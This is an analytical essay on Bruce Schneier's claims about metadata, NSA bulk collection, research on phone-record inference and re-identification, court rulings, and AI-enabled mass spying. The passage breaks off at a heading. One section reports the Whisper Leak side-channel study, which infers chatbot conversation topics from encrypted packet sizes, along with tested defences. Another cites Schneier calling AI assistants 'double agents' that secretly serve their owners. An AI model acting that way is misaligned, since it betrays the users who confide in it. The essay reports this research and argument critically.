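# Bruce Schneier on metadata, mass surveillance and AI-enabled mass spying

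## What Schneier claimed about metadata, 2013 to 2015

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer and security technologist who has written several books on security and privacy. In 2013 he helped the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the *Guardian* newspaper analyse some of the more technical documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA).

Between 2013 and 2015, Schneier argued that a government that records whom people call, when and from where is surveilling them, even if nobody listens to the calls. In December 2023, he added that he expects AI to let governments and companies process what people say as well. This later argument relies on distinctions he drew in the earlier one, the most basic being between metadata and content.

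Metadata is data about a communication or an act, such as its parties, time, length and place. Content is what the people involved said or wrote. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove compares metadata to the envelope of a posted letter and content to the letter inside.

### The telephone records programme

The *Guardian* published the first Snowden story, which concerned phone records, on 5 June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, confirmed in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) that the NSA was obtaining records of most Americans' calls on an ongoing basis. This was bulk collection, meaning that the NSA gathered records on a whole population without first choosing suspects. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests in secret, had approved the programme in 2006 under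 Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act and renewed it 34 times by August 2013.

The U.S. government described the phone records the NSA held in a white paper, *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013). The records gave the numbers at each end of a call and its date, time and duration. The court's orders did not allow the NSA to collect the words spoken, the callers' names, addresses or financial details, or the location of mobile phones. Analysts could search only from a "seed", usually a phone number, for which a designated official had found reasonable suspicion of a link to a particular foreign terrorist organisation. They could then retrieve numbers up to three "hops" away, meaning the seed's contacts, those contacts' contacts, and one further set. Fewer than 300 seeds met the standard in 2012, but if every number had been in touch with 100 others, a single seed could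 lead to as many as a million numbers. The government said it needed everybody's records because nobody could know in advance which ones analysts would need.

Officials responded to the public alarm by pointing out that the records did not include what people said on calls. President Obama said "Nobody is listening to your telephone calls", and Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said "This is just metadata". The Japan Times quoted both with some scorn in *Beware NSA knows the power of your metadata* (2013). The officials' defence accurately described the phone programme, but Schneier objected to calling the records "just" metadata.

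### The private detective

By September 2013 many people had attacked the "just metadata" line, but Schneier thought their arguments too subtle to convey quickly. His blog post *Metadata Equals Surveillance* (2013) offered a shorter one. A detective hired to eavesdrop on someone would bug the office, tap the phone, perhaps open the mail, and report the details of that person's communications. If he were hired instead to put the person under surveillance, he would report where the person went, whom he talked to, what he looked at and what he bought, all of which is metadata. Schneier concluded that a government that collects metadata on people is putting them under surveillance, whether it collects it on one person or the whole country. He applied the same reasoning to Google.

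Darryl Daugherty, a working investigator in Bangkok, complained in the comments that real detectives don't tap phones or open letters and would throw out a client who asked them to. He was defending his trade's reputation, but he had also noticed that the job in the example that yields metadata is the one a detective can lawfully sell. That may be part of why "just metadata" sounded reassuring.

In *Metadata = Surveillance* (2014), an essay for security professionals in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Schneier reworked the example so that the surveillance report also included how long the subject spoke to each person, whom he wrote to and what he read. He complained that newspapers covered what the NSA collected but hardly ever how it analysed the data, and he asked researchers to work out what a secret police could do by combining everyone's calling records, purchases, browsing and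 social media histories. He also found it suspicious that President Obama always spoke of "listening", since a machine could record and transcribe calls without anyone listening. Schneier thought this "far more likely to be true" but cited no document for it, and the government ruled out recording, at least under the phone programme, in its white paper.

The fullest version of the argument is in *Data and Goliath*, Schneier's 2015 book. In a keynote adapted from it, which Technology and Society published, he added evidence, chiefly a Stanford experiment with the phone records of about 500 volunteers, and the slogan "data is content, and metadata is context". He then discussed web searches, which don't fit the slogan well. A search contains a person's own words, often very private ones, yet the NSA classed search terms as metadata because they are part of the web address. Schneier ended by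 calling the difference between data and metadata largely an illusion, since all of it is data about us. That conclusion is odd, because his detective example depends heavily on the difference. He is probably best read as saying that the line between the two is a poor guide to what deserves protection.

The book also broadened the criticism of companies. David Cole, a Georgetown law professor who reviewed it for The New York Review of Books, summarised its argument that the NSA did not have to build a vast database on innocent people because corporations had already built one and the agency only needed access. Cole accepted this but thought government surveillance differed from corporate surveillance, since Google cannot jail anyone or open a tax investigation.

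### Two searches that need everyone's records

The 2014 essay is most concrete about mobile phone locations. It draws on a *Washington Post* investigation, *NSA Tracking Cellphone Locations Worldwide, Snowden Documents Show* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013), which reported that the NSA was gathering nearly five billion location records a day worldwide. The agency analysed them with a set of tools called CO-TRAVELER, and Schneier picked out two uses.

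One search is for secret meetings. The analyst looks for pairs of phones that move towards each other, switch off for an hour or so, and come back on while moving apart. People turn their phones off so that no network can place them together, but the analyst can spot the meeting from the matching gaps. (Gellman and Soltani describe a looser signal, nearby phones that repeatedly power off and on together.) The other search is for people who are tailing someone. The analyst starts from a phone of interest and looks for any other phone that keeps moving in step with it. In a follow-up article, *New Documents Show How the NSA Infers Relationships* (2013), Soltani and Gellman described a tool of this kind, code-named Fast Follower, which the NSA developed to spot people following American case officers abroad.

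Both searches need records on everybody in the area searched, not only on suspects. In the search for meetings, the analyst starts without a name, so any two phones could be a pair. A city with a million phones contains about 500 billion possible pairs. A computer can narrow these down quickly, for instance to phones that went dark in the same half hour, but only if somebody has logged when all the phones went dark. In the search for a tail, the analyst knows one phone and is looking for the other, which could belong to anybody in the city. This takes data from one city instead of the whole world, but it still takes records on everybody there, and if the question comes up only afterwards, somebody must have kept them. Gellman and Soltani make the general point that these tools do not depend on "knowing a particular target in advance, or even suspecting one".

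It is less clear how well the searches worked, partly because colleagues who share a commute also move together. One contractor had built a model to find phones that stayed close to a CIA officer's path. According to a report on the model quoted by Gellman and Soltani, operational analysts had not validated its results. Schneier had good grounds for saying that bulk records make new kinds of question possible, but weaker grounds for assuming that the answers were reliable.

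### Three different claims

Schneier makes three claims about metadata in these pieces, and they need different support. Readers can easily blur them into a general sense that collecting metadata is as bad as wiretapping.

Schneier's claim that collecting metadata is surveillance is mostly about what the word means. He uses "surveillance" for recording what people do, and "eavesdropping" (in later work, "spying") for learning what they say to one another. Given that usage, the detective example is more or less enough to establish the claim, because someone a detective has followed to the office and back for a month has been under surveillance even if the detective learned little.

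The claim that metadata reveals as much as content is empirical and could be false. It predates Schneier's post. In a June 2013 interview, excerpted in the blogger Juan Cole's *Who you Call is Far more Revealing than what you Say* (2013), the mathematician Susan Landau said that metadata shows "what you do as opposed to what you say". She described a woman who phones from the hospital where she is having a mammogram, hears from her doctor later that day and then calls a surgeon. Robert Thau, a reader of Schneier's post, gave the example of a call to arrange a meeting for six o'clock next Tuesday. The words reveal almost nothing, but who is calling matters a great deal if one party is newly married and the other works at a shelter for battered women. Both examples are convincing, but both depend on a phone number that is itself revealing. If two old friends talk for an hour every Sunday, the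 record shows that they are friends, but only the content would show that one of them is about to leave her husband. In the Technology and Society keynote, Schneier put the claim more carefully than the slogans do, saying that metadata "can be" much more revealing, especially in the aggregate.

Schneier's third claim was that the contents of conversations can be more important than metadata when you are watching one person, but metadata is far more useful when you are watching an entire population. WIRED used this comparison to introduce an excerpt from the book in *NSA Doesn’t Need to Spy on Your Calls to Learn Your Secrets* (2015). The comparison limits his claim about what metadata reveals, because if content can matter more for one person, metadata does not always reveal as much. The passage doesn't explain why metadata becomes more useful than content at the scale of a population.

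David Cole wrote in a 2014 article, which Techdirt quoted in *Michael Hayden Gleefully Admits*, that searching huge amounts of metadata is technically much easier than listening to millions of phone calls. Call records also come in fixed fields, so a computer can match any record against any other, and the U.S. government argued that the valuable connections only appear in a large volume of records. This matching would be useful even if listening to calls were just as easy. Cole's point, however, depended on the technology of the time, and Schneier argued in his 2023 essay that AI was changing this.

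### How far the detective example fits

The detective's second report covers movements, conversations, letters, reading and shopping. The phone programme covered only conversations that took place by telephone, so its records fell short of the surveillance in Schneier's story. It also identified people by number rather than name, but this was not much of an obstacle, since the FBI could look a number up in public sources or subpoena the phone company for the subscriber.

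In the 2014 essay, Schneier said that the NSA was collecting everything in the detective's report. That may be a fair description of the agency as a whole, but it treats several programmes as one. The location records came from a separate programme aimed at foreigners, which incidentally collected records from some American phones. Officials told Gellman and Soltani that no intelligence agency was intentionally gathering phone locations in bulk inside the United States. The example therefore describes what someone could learn by joining many databases, which fits Schneier's call for research on combined databases. It is a weaker argument against the narrower programme that Obama and Feinstein were defending than Schneier implied when he ended the 2013 post with "it's that simple".

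### Baker and Hayden

Schneier cited two former officials to support his case. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, had said that metadata "absolutely tells you everything about somebody's life" and that with enough of it "you don't really need content". Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, had said, "We kill people based on metadata." Both men were defending the NSA's collection at the time, which makes their admissions more credible but also complicates them.

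Baker's remark seems to have reached print through Alan Rusbridger, then the *Guardian*'s editor, in an essay for the 21 November 2013 issue of The New York Review of Books. Truthdig's *Guardian Editor Discusses Snowden Leaks and a Security State Run Amok* quotes the passage, in which Rusbridger says Baker made the remark in "a recent discussion in New York" and added that it is rather embarrassing how predictable people are. The discussion was probably a television taping that autumn at which the two men shared a stage. Wolf, who was in the audience, writes in *When the U.S. Transforms Journalists Into Spies* (2013) that Baker repeatedly insisted the NSA's conduct was lawful, but she does not mention the line about metadata.

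Baker had already set out his defence to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July, in testimony for the *Oversight Hearing on FISA Surveillance Programs* (2013). He said that collecting data "isn't the same as actually looking at it", and that the NSA had looked at the records of only 300 subscribers in the previous year. The government ordinarily has to show that records are relevant before collecting them, but here it collected them first and had to show relevance before each search. Baker thought the risk of abuse was about the same, because in both cases the public has to trust officials and judges to follow the rules.

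This is a better reply to Schneier's detective example than "just metadata" was, because the detective's client reads the report, whereas most of the NSA's records went unread. A closer comparison would be a detective who follows everyone in town, locks the reports in a cabinet and reads one only when he has grounds for suspicion. Most people would probably still say that he had been watching them, but they might reasonably mind it less. Schneier's equation of metadata with surveillance doesn't account for that difference.

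Hayden spoke in April 2014, in a debate with David Cole at Johns Hopkins University. Cole had just read out Baker's remark, according to Just Security's *Video Clip of Former Director of NSA and CIA*. *Ex-NSA Chief* (ABC News, 2014) quotes Hayden's answer at length. He called Baker's description "absolutely correct", said the line that Schneier quotes, and immediately added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." By "this" he apparently meant Americans' phone records, which he said were kept in a "lockbox" that the NSA could open only under strict limits. The killing involved foreign targets. Two months before the debate, *The Intercept* had reported that the government used information about phone calls, not necessarily their content, to track people for drone strikes.

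Schneier quoted only the first half of Hayden's answer. That half is fair evidence that intelligence agencies find metadata powerful, but it does not show that anyone used the domestic phone records this way, which Hayden was denying. Acting on metadata also does not show that the metadata was right. In his review for The New York Review of Books, Cole retells a case from 2010 in which American forces tracked a phone they had linked to a Taliban leader and killed the man carrying it. They had linked the wrong phone, and the man they killed had been campaigning for his nephew in a parliamentary election.

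Hayden asked his audience to distinguish "what might be done with what is being done". He said nobody used the phone records to map Americans' social networks or patterns of behaviour, although he allowed that one could argue such a map would be useful. His assurance covered only current practice, which could change while the records still existed. According to ABC News, an expert panel set up by the White House had recommended ending the mass collection because it feared that senior officials might one day decide that the database was "there for the plucking".

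## The metadata claim tested by researchers and courts

Schneier relied mostly on anecdotes when he claimed that metadata reveals as much as content. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell, computer scientists at Stanford University, tested part of the claim on real phone records and published the results in 2016 as *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata*. Schneier's 2015 keynote had drawn on an early version of their experiment.

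### What phone records gave away

The researchers wrote an Android app that copied the call and text logs from volunteers' phones. Akpan (2016) reports in *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* that 823 adults supplied records of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts. The app recorded the numbers at each end, the time and the length, but none of the words.

Officials had stressed that the NSA's records contained no names, so the researchers tested whether they could match phone numbers to names. They ran 30,000 randomly chosen numbers through Facebook, Yelp and Google Places and matched 32% of them to a person or business. With a $19.95 public records service and 70 minutes of Google searches, they reached 82%. The higher figure presumably comes from a small sample, since 70 minutes is too short to search for 30,000 numbers. *MetaPhone: The NSA's Got Your Number* (Web Policy,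 2013) describes a trial run in which the group searched for 100 numbers by hand.

Many organisations serve a single purpose, so one call can reveal a lot about the caller. In an early report on 546 of the volunteers, Mutchler (2014) found that 57% had at least one call with a health service, 10% with a legal service and 7% with a business that sells or repairs guns. Series of calls revealed more. One volunteer spoke at length with cardiologists, had calls with a laboratory and a pharmacy, and rang a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another called a shop specialising in AR semiautomatic rifles and the customer service line of a company that makes them. Using public sources, the researchers confirmed that the first volunteer had a heart condition and the second owned a gun.

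They did not check three other cases because the matters were too sensitive to ask about. One volunteer had called a hotline for a drug used only for relapsing multiple sclerosis. Another had a long early-morning call with her sister and, starting two days later, phoned Planned Parenthood repeatedly. The third contacted a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a head shop within three weeks. Mutchler thought this volunteer was starting to grow marijuana. That is a reasonable guess, but people also use hydroponics to grow vegetables and call locksmiths when they lose their keys.

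The researchers checked some of their guesses against the volunteers' Facebook profiles. They assumed that each person belonged to the religion whose organizations they phoned most, and were right for 11 out of 15. They identified romantic partners from call volume with about 80% accuracy. Call records could also give a rough idea of where many people lived, even without any location data. Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) reports that the researchers got the current city right for 57% of participants by finding the largest cluster of businesses each person called and taking its middle.

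The researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative", as quoted by Boing Boing (2016). Everyone in it had an Android phone and was willing to install an app that copied their call logs. The five cases were the ones that stood out, and nobody knows how many equally suggestive patterns would have misled an analyst. On the other hand, the methods were basic, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Your call and text records are far more revealing than you think* that the NSA has vastly more data and resources than academics.

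Nobody listened to the volunteers' calls, so the study also couldn't compare metadata with content. It is good evidence that phone records can expose very private facts, but it doesn't show whether they expose as much as a wiretap would.

### Two hops from a suspect

An analyst could also retrieve the records of people the suspect had never spoken to. In 2014 President Obama cut the NSA's limit from three hops to two, so that searches stopped at the contacts of a suspect's contacts. According to PBS, the panel of experts he had appointed assumed that each phone had 100 contacts, which gives 10,000 numbers within two hops. The Stanford researchers estimated from their volunteers' records that two hops would reach about 25,000 people and, by Akpan's account, that three would reach 20 million. Chicago Policy Review notes that the two-hop figure holds even after the researchers limited the records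 to 18 months and removed nationwide hubs.

A hub is a number that very many people call. Web Policy's *MetaPhone: The NSA Three-Hop* (2013) shows that only one pair of volunteers had ever phoned each other, but adding T-Mobile's voicemail number to the map linked 17.5% of them. T-Mobile had over 45 million subscribers at the time. An agency can easily discard a voicemail number, but a busy pharmacy or pizzeria is also a hub, though it links fewer people.

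An analyst could retrieve the records of all 25,000 people, though most of them would probably never attract attention. Baker reassured the Senate that the NSA had looked at the records of only 300 subscribers in a year, but if each of 300 seeds exposed a separate 25,000 people, the total would be 7.5 million, even under the stricter two-hop limit.

### Being unique and being named

Removing names from location records does little to make people hard to tell apart. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of mobile phone data on 1.5 million people, with positions recorded hourly and to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to distinguish 95% of these people from everyone else in the dataset.

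The percentage depends on the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of phone users in Shenzhen, found that four points singled out nearly 75% of them. Being in a larger dataset protects people only slightly. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, three points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million.

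Someone who has only the dataset may know that user 48,213 was the one person at those four places, but they need outside information to learn who user 48,213 is. A colleague who remembers where you were on four occasions could pick out your record and then see where you spent every night for fifteen months. This is easy to do to one person, but doing it to everybody requires a second dataset with names in it, or an automated way of linking records to people, which researchers have since attempted with large language models (LLMs). The phone company doesn't need either because it already has the names.

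### Topics of encrypted conversations

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a paper by two Microsoft researchers, tested whether metadata could reveal the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation. A chatbot produces its answer in small pieces of text called tokens and usually sends them as it goes. Encryption scrambles each piece but adds only a constant to its length, so an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can see the sequence of packet sizes and the gaps between them. Answers on the same topic tend to produce similar sequences, which a classifier can learn to recognise.

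McDonald and Bar Or chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had an LLM phrase the question in 100 ways. They sent each version up to 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the traffic and tested them on phrasings they had held back.

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. An eavesdropper can usually raise precision by flagging only the clearest cases, but will then miss more of the others. Precision also depends on how common the topic is. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 5 to 20%, which means the eavesdropper would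 miss most of the money laundering conversations but flag no ordinary ones.

The 100% precision figure most likely means that there were no false alarms among only about 2,340 ordinary questions, a fifth of the Quora set. For four of the models, precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is exactly the drop that a single false alarm among that many questions would produce. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,000 would more likely than not pass such a test, but its precision at 20% recall would be only about 9% if ordinary conversations outnumbered target ones by 10,000 to one. McDonald and Bar Or warn that they are extrapolating and advise a conservative reading. They also tested single questions, and expect longer conversations to leak more.

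The researchers tried three defences and measured the attack's success against each with a score that combines precision and recall, where 100% is perfect. Adding random text to each piece, which OpenAI and Microsoft adopted after the researchers alerted them, lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, though the score for one model fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Even small drops can matter when the topic is rare, because a few extra false alarms can ruin the eavesdropper's precision. The researchers thought random padding probably made the attack impractical for now, but stressed that no defence removed the leak completely.

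*Whisper Leak* is closer than the Stanford study to Schneier's comparison of metadata with content, because the metadata reveals something about the words themselves, though only their topic. An eavesdropper would still not know what the user had asked or why.

### Did the phone records catch terrorists?

Two official bodies examined whether the NSA's phone programme worked. One was President Obama's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. Its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), concluded that the programme was "not essential to preventing attacks", as Ross (2013) reported for ABC News, although it credited other NSA work with preventing some. Richard Clarke, a panel member, saw "no real need" for the government to store the records.

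The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board went further in January 2014, saying it could not identify "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*, it also knew of no case in which the programme had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot. The Board had received classified briefings and had let the intelligence agencies check its facts on effectiveness, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the finding. Three of its five members wanted to end the programme. A later Board report records that the other two wanted to keep it until there was an adequate alternative.

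Supporters of the programme replied that the lack of a success story did not make it worthless. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA who had sat on the Review Group, wrote that the programme would likely have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001 and might prevent the next one. The top four members of the congressional intelligence committees also strongly disagreed with the panel's recommendations. Both objections appear in *A Critique of the Recommendations* by the Center for Security Policy, an advocacy group hostile to the panel. Dice (2014) reported that the White House also rejected the Board's conclusions.

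Morell defends the programme as a kind of insurance, which may still be useful after several years without a claim. But analysts could search the records only by starting from a suspicious number, and an analyst who has one can ask the phone companies for its contacts. The case for holding everybody's records is stronger for searches that begin without a suspect, such as the CO-TRAVELER search for secret meetings. A National Academy of Sciences panel asked whether any technology could replace bulk collection, and one of its members, Michael Kearns, told Akpan that the short answer was "not really", because agencies don't know in advance whose data they will need. The official reviews of the phone programme don't show how well searches without a suspect work.

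Records can reveal a great deal about people and still be bad at finding terrorists, because terrorists are so rare. If 3,000 people in a country of 300 million were plotting attacks, a computer that flagged 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 2,970 plotters and three million innocent people. Only about one flag in a thousand would be right. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues similarly that machine learning has inherent performance limits when governments use it for mass surveillance. The Stanford researchers had an easier task because they could pick the volunteers whose calls stood out, and did not have to find every heart patient in the country without flagging anyone else. The phone programme's poor record therefore does not count against Schneier's claim about privacy, and the Stanford results do not show that bulk collection makes anyone safer.

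### What the courts have accepted

American courts have judged the collection of metadata under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police had asked a phone company to log the numbers dialled from a robbery suspect's home. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because the suspect had voluntarily given those numbers to the company. This reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, left call records with much weaker protection than the calls themselves.

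Two federal judges disagreed about whether it covered the NSA's programme. Judge Leon held that the programme was probably unconstitutional because metadata reflects "a wealth of detail" about a person's associations. Judge Pauley dismissed a challenge by the American Civil Liberties Union and, as Mutchler recounts, rejected the fear of sensitive inferences as a "parade of horribles". In May 2015 a federal appeals court overturned Pauley's decision in *ACLU v. Clapper* without deciding the constitutional question. It held that Section 215, which allowed the government to demand records relevant to an investigation, did not extend to everybody's records.

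Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a month later. According to Landau's *Categorizing Uses of Communications Metadata* (2020), the Act ended bulk collection but still let the government obtain call records, and the programme had already lost much of its value.

The Supreme Court has been more receptive on location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the government conducts a search when it obtains records of which antennas a person's phone has used. It noted that this kind of tracking "runs against everyone", not only suspects, and lets the police look back in time. The searches Schneier described depend on both features.

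The US Supreme Court extended this in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a geofence warrant, which is a demand for a company's data on phones that were in an area at a given time. They asked Google for anonymised data on phones within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. They then narrowed the list, got two hours of movements for the remaining phones, and asked for identities. Google, which had the names all along, identified three people, including Okello Chatrie.

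The Court held that taking Chatrie's location data was a search, even though the data covered a short period and he had let Google collect it. Totenberg and Martin (2026), in *Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants*, reported that the Court ruled 6–3 that geofencing violates the Fourth Amendment. The holding in the Court's official summary is narrower, because police can lawfully search with a valid warrant. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, also notes that the Court did not ban access to location histories. The case concerned data that police demanded from a company, not data that an agency buys from a broker.

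The Court has accepted much of Schneier's point for location records but not for the phone records he started with. In both cases it contrasted location data with "telephone numbers and bank records", which it considers much less revealing. The Stanford results suggest that this contrast is overstated, since the researchers inferred heart disease and often a home city from telephone numbers. The Court also compared Google's location histories to private emails and documents, which treats location data more like content but keeps the distinction between content and metadata.

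There is a reasonable case for keeping the legal line between metadata and content. A phone company needs the number to connect a call but doesn't need to know what the callers say. Police often need call records to gather enough evidence for a warrant, so some investigations would never start if the records required one too. The line also gives officers a rule they can apply before seeing the data, whereas a rule based on how revealing the records are might require someone to look at them first.

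Landau thinks any line between content and metadata must be somewhat arbitrary, and she borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. In the days of switchboards, a caller might ask the operator for "Pennsylvania 6-5000". Those words were content in the conversation with the operator and metadata for the call that followed. The example can also support the line, because the words are clearly one or the other in each conversation. Landau's stronger point is that on the internet, the same data can change from content to metadata as it passes through different layers of the network.

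The case for the line is strongest when the police want one suspect's call records. It is much weaker for a database of everybody's calls, because the police don't need everybody's records to start investigating one suspect.

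## The 2023 argument that AI makes mass spying possible

In December 2023, Schneier returned to his example of a private detective in an essay for the online magazine Slate, *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*. The detective could either follow someone or bug their home. The internet had made only the first of these cheap, because phones, payment cards and apps now record where people go and what they buy. Someone still had to listen to what a bug picked up, but Schneier argued that AI was about to change that.

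Schneier noted that governments have long been able to tap phones and plant bugs, but could spy on only a few targets because they lacked enough people to make sense of the conversations. LLMs can summarise an hour-long meeting on one page and sort millions of conversations by topic. He concluded that the shortage of listeners would stop protecting people, and that mass spying would follow mass surveillance. He admitted that LLMs, like human listeners, missed things and made mistakes, but he expected the tools to improve every year.

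He then imagined that someone with access to everybody's conversations could ask who had discussed a certain topic in the past month and how the discussion had changed. They could ask whether anyone had told a person to do something that person did, or who was plotting a crime, spreading a rumour or planning to attend a political protest. To uncover an organisation, they would look for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, and then for those who receive the instructions from them. To find a person's confidants, they would look at whom that person tells secrets.

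These searches only work if somebody has kept the conversations. Schneier predicted that "all the data will be saved", but he acknowledged that the companies behind voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa weren't yet saving what the devices overheard. He expected advertisers to change that. Google once talked about using the content of Gmail messages to choose advertisements but later stopped, "almost certainly", Schneier wrote, because the keywords it collected were poor. He thought that once AI can identify people's moods and secrets, advertisers will demand them, and after one company starts collecting them, the others will soon follow. This prediction relies on his explanation of Google's decision, which is a guess. If Google stopped partly because users disliked the practice, they could still object to it when the AI is better.

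Companies may not need hidden microphones if people give the content to AI assistants themselves. In *AI and Trust*, a talk he gave that September, Schneier (2023) called internet services "double agents" that seem to work for their users while secretly working for their owners, and said AI assistants would be no different. A good assistant has to know a lot about its user, and people will tend to confide in it as a friend.

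### How this changes the 2015 comparison

Schneier did not explain in 2015 why metadata should be far more useful than content for watching a whole population, but he seems to have given the reason in a January 2024 interview with the security company Malwarebytes (*In conversation*, 2024). He said computers could easily interpret locations and the "from" and "to" lines of emails but not what people said, and "we didn't have the people" to listen to everything.

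On this account, metadata was more useful in bulk partly because nobody could read content in bulk. If AI can, metadata loses that advantage but keeps others. A call record shows exactly which number phoned which, whereas an LLM's summary may be wrong, and metadata often stays visible when a message is encrypted. Several of the searches Schneier describes also need both content and metadata. Tracing an order through an organisation, for instance, requires the words of the order and a record of who spoke to whom.

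### What it would cost to listen to everyone

If the 10 million people in a country each speak for 20 minutes a day, they produce 3.3 million hours of speech daily. Listening to it all would take over 400,000 people working eight hours a day, or about one inhabitant in 24. At $15 an hour, their wages would come to $50 million a day. Only a police state would consider this, and Schneier himself drew a comparison with East Germany in the interview, saying, without giving a source, that something like 10% of the population there spied on the other 90%.

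An automated system would transcribe the speech and then have an LLM read the text. An hour of speech is about 12,000 tokens, so the LLM would read 40 billion tokens a day. Suppose transcription costs 20 cents per hour of speech and reading costs $1 per million tokens. These are round numbers for illustration, since prices vary widely between suppliers and change often. Transcription would then cost about $670,000 a day and reading $40,000, a total of 7 cents per person per day, or about a seventieth of the wage bill. Even if both prices were ten times higher, the system would cost only a seventh as much as the listeners.

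A government would pay to transcribe conversations once, but it would pay an LLM to read the transcripts again whenever it had a new question. Rereading a month of everybody's conversations would take 1.2 trillion tokens and cost $1.2 million at the same price. A state can afford that, but probably not every time an officer has a suspicion, so an agency would more likely search stored summaries first and give the LLM only the promising conversations. Emails and text messages would cost even less to process because they need no transcription.

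Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much the same. In *The age of spying*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) quotes his warning that recordings once too numerous to sort through "could all be transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated" with AI.

The sum above leaves out the cost of obtaining the conversations, which may be the harder part. David Ruiz, who interviewed Schneier for Malwarebytes, suggested that some people would take comfort in knowing that Apple can't look at their iMessages. Schneier replied that "it's all economics" and talked about Google and Zoom, which could use their customers' conversations but say they don't. Those companies may well change their minds for economic reasons. But cheaper reading doesn't help a company that cannot read its users' messages, and someone who wants those messages still has to break into a phone or persuade one of the people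 in the conversation to hand them over.

### Speech search before LLMs

Others had noticed years earlier that the need for human labour was becoming less of a limit on surveillance. Senator Ron Wyden told The Intercept (2015) that governments' limited resources had protected privacy for centuries and that mass surveillance was becoming "increasingly cheap and easy". Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at Stanford, said in Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text* that "the economics of surveillance have totally changed". Both were responding to software the NSA had been using for about a decade.

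*For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006), an NSA document that Snowden leaked, described this software to the agency's staff. A prototype called RHINEHART, introduced in 2004, let analysts search for spoken words in calls as they came in and in months of old recordings. Its developers thought of it as "Google for Voice". A newer system was due to start work in Baghdad in September 2006 and would index a million recordings a day. In one case, analysts searched Persian calls for "negotiations" or "America" and found an important Iranian target discussing the new Iraqi government.

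The government also searched written messages by machine. *Protecting the Fourth Amendment in the Information Age* describes how it scanned the content of internet traffic for messages to, from or mentioning its targets. It is less clear how widely the NSA used speech search. The Intercept could not establish which calls the agency transcribed or how often. Robert Litt, the intelligence community's chief lawyer, complained that The Intercept's reporting ignored the difference between what the NSA could do and what the law allowed.

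Schneier knew that computers could search for keywords, but he reasonably called this primitive. An analyst who searches for "detonator" will find engineers and film fans, and will miss plotters who call the bomb a cake. Somebody must then listen to the matches and decide what they mean. An LLM can notice a threat that uses none of the expected words, and can often tell when someone who uses several of them is joking. The essay's premise that spying needed human labour is a little too simple, because computers could already find words in bulk, although people had to choose the words and judge the results.

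### Whether a machine can invade privacy

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, would not have regarded most of this as spying. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005), he wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. He thought computer sifting protected people, since it kept most private data away from intelligence officers. On his view, a government could run every conversation in the country through an LLM and affect the privacy only of those whose conversations an officer then read.

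Schneier had answered this kind of argument in *Surveillance by Algorithm* in March 2014. A Google executive had compared a computer reading your email to your dog seeing you naked. Schneier replied that a dog can't remember the details or tell anyone. A computer may store what it receives and alert a person to it, hackers may steal the copy, and the FBI may demand it from the company. Schneier considers it surveillance whenever somebody could look at the data.

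That standard again makes no distinction between a locked archive and an open one. But LLMs weaken Posner's position in a way neither man was discussing. The computers he had in mind searched for names, addresses and phone numbers and passed on the messages that matched, whereas an LLM can pass on the meaning of a conversation. An officer who reads the summary "she plans to leave her husband and hasn't told him" has learned the secret without opening the conversation. The ACLU similarly said that a more intelligent eavesdropper, whether human or machine, picks up more and subtler information.

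A computer can also act on a conversation without showing it to anyone, for example by changing which advertisements a person sees or picking them for an airport search. Posner's argument still holds for a system that deletes everything about the people it doesn't flag, if outsiders can check that it does.

Posner recognised one danger, that officials might use what they read to blackmail or intimidate political opponents. He thought this unlikely because American government had become "a sieve" and could not keep such a thing secret. Yet the secret court approved the phone records programme the year after he wrote, and the Snowden leak did not confirm it until seven years later.

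### False alarms

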